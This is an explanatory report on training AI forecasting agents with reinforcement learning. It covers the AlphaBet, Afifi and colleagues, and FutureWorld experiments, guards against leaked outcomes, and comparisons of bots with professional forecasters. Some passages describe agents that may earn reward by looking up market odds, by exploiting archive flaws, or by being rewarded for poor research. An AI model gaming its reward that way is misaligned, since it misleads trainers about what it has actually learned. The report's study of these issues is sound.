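A trained agent may score better because it finds better evidence or because it draws better probabilities from the same evidence. To separate the two, the AlphaBet researchers saved the articles the model found before training and those it found after. They then had both versions forecast from each set without further searching.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
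|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Training improved the score by 0.074, from 0.702 to 0.628. About a fifth of that (0.015) came from finding better articles and the rest from better judgement. Two unrelated models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also did slightly better with the articles found after training, so those articles were more useful. Even with no articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.035, so much of what it learned was how to set sensible probabilities before reading anything.

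Afifi and colleagues found a similar pattern with live web search. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,113 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, making one pass through the set with eight attempts per question. Training lowered the model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128. In a variant without search or market prices, the error fell by 39%, so this improvement doesn't depend on searching.

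The trained model also searched less, attempting an average of 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8. Afifi and colleagues see this as discipline, because the model stopped repeating searches that had returned little. Part of the drop may come from the model learning to stay within the environment's limit of three searches per question, which the untrained model's average exceeded. The model may also have learned that searching was unrewarding in this environment, where a filter removed many pages. On the live web, searching less could make it miss good evidence.

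An agent can earn a good reward with little evidence, as one of their examples shows. The trained agent was asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a replay date of 11 June. The filter rejected the first two pages it tried to open, and its second search returned a single article, from August 2024. The agent answered 20%. No meeting took place, so it received a good Brier score of 0.04, which in training would have reinforced poor research.

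On 265 later questions, the trained model scored 0.254 on the usual scale of 0 to 1, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 and cost about 20 times as much to run. With this many questions, a difference of 0.002 is far too small to distinguish from luck. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than all five models. The questions were hard because the researchers had kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market itself scored 0.189.

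A better archive gives an agent more to find, but most of the gain in AlphaBet came from judgement, which a model can practise on a modest collection of news without buying access to a large archive. An agent might gain more from learning to search if it trained on an archive of the broad web, but neither experiment tested that.

### Waiting for real outcomes

A trainer can avoid replays by asking about future events and waiting for the outcomes. Han and colleagues built FutureWorld, released in April 2026, to do this every day. Software gathers possible events from 72 websites, turns them into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions and keeps 500. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. At 20:00 the agent searches the live web and makes its forecasts. At 20:30 the next day the software looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards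 and adjusts the model.

The researchers trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They saved a copy of each model every day and later tested all the copies on a single day, using the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from one copy to the next. The models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not been trained on.

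This method needs no archive, and the agent can't find an outcome that doesn't exist yet, but it produces usable questions slowly. Over five observed days, the software could not find an answer to about 36% of the questions at the scheduled time and discarded them. That leaves roughly 320 usable questions a day, or 2,600 over the whole run. Discarding questions may also bias the training, because some of them were about events that organisers had postponed or cancelled, for which the answer to "Will it happen by tomorrow?" is usually no.

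Longer forecasts make the wait much worse. If the agent forecasts an event 90 days away, the reward arrives 90 daily updates later, when the model that made the forecast has changed. Replays can cover the same 90 days as fast as the computers allow. The two methods work well together. Replays can provide most of the practice, and live questions can test whether the agent has learned to forecast rather than exploit flaws in the archive.

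### Keeping out answers and market prices

The experiments differ in how well they keep an agent from finding leaked outcomes or copying market prices.

| Experiment | Protection against later information | Protection against copying market prices |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast-Dojo and AlphaBet | A frozen corpus, limited to articles dated on or before the replay date | The agent gets no prices and can search only news |
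| Do Your Own Research | A list of blocked sites, a date check, and a review of each result by Claude Haiku | The list blocks prediction markets and known copies, and the price tools are hidden in training |
| FutureWorld | The outcome doesn't exist yet | None |

Forecast-Dojo's protection has a small gap. It dates an article by the publication or modification date in the page's own data, and uses the capture time only if there is no such date. If an editor added later news before the crawler captured the page, the article could be dated too early. CC-News collects pages continuously, so the delay before capture should usually be short. In Do Your Own Research, the Claude Haiku filter made no mistakes on a set of labelled examples, but it faces the same difficulties as other filters for live search.

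News articles sometimes quote betting odds, so neither approach is likely to remove every price. In Afifi and colleagues' tests, agents that could see the market price scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Removing the price made the leading models' scores worse by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest training effect the researchers measured. An agent that trains with the price visible also gets little practice for the many questions that have no market.

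Han and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could look up prediction markets, which could be a substantial advantage. Some of FutureWorld's improvement may therefore come from learning to look up market odds. That skill is useful for live forecasting, but it isn't what the training was meant to teach.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI forecasters became much stronger in 2025 and 2026, at first mostly without special training. Mantic, a company that builds them, said the most successful approach in tournaments had been to combine an off-the-shelf model with software that gathers evidence for it. Mantic then trained an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions. According to Afifi and colleagues, the trained model performed marginally better than Gemini 3 Pro. Training raised its score by 7 points when it had research to read and by 3 points when it didn't.

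In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In August, with a bot leading the Cup and AI agents in five of the top ten places, he judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they had come close. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results are public. His essay also cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI agents were statistically level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench.

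In the most careful direct comparison, Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than nine times in ten. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. The average bot is far weaker than the best, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

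A new method therefore has to improve on agents that already forecast about as well as professionals. AlphaBet and Do Your Own Research don't show such an improvement, because they started from weaker models and their trained agents still trail the market.

*Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* argues that training can go further if the agent can search a cached copy of the internet, which Time Portal offers. Epochal has not published any result from training a forecaster this way. 量子位 wrote four days after the launch that it remained to be seen how well agents would forecast after practising in Time Portal. The 347-question test compared replays with live forecasts and involved no training.
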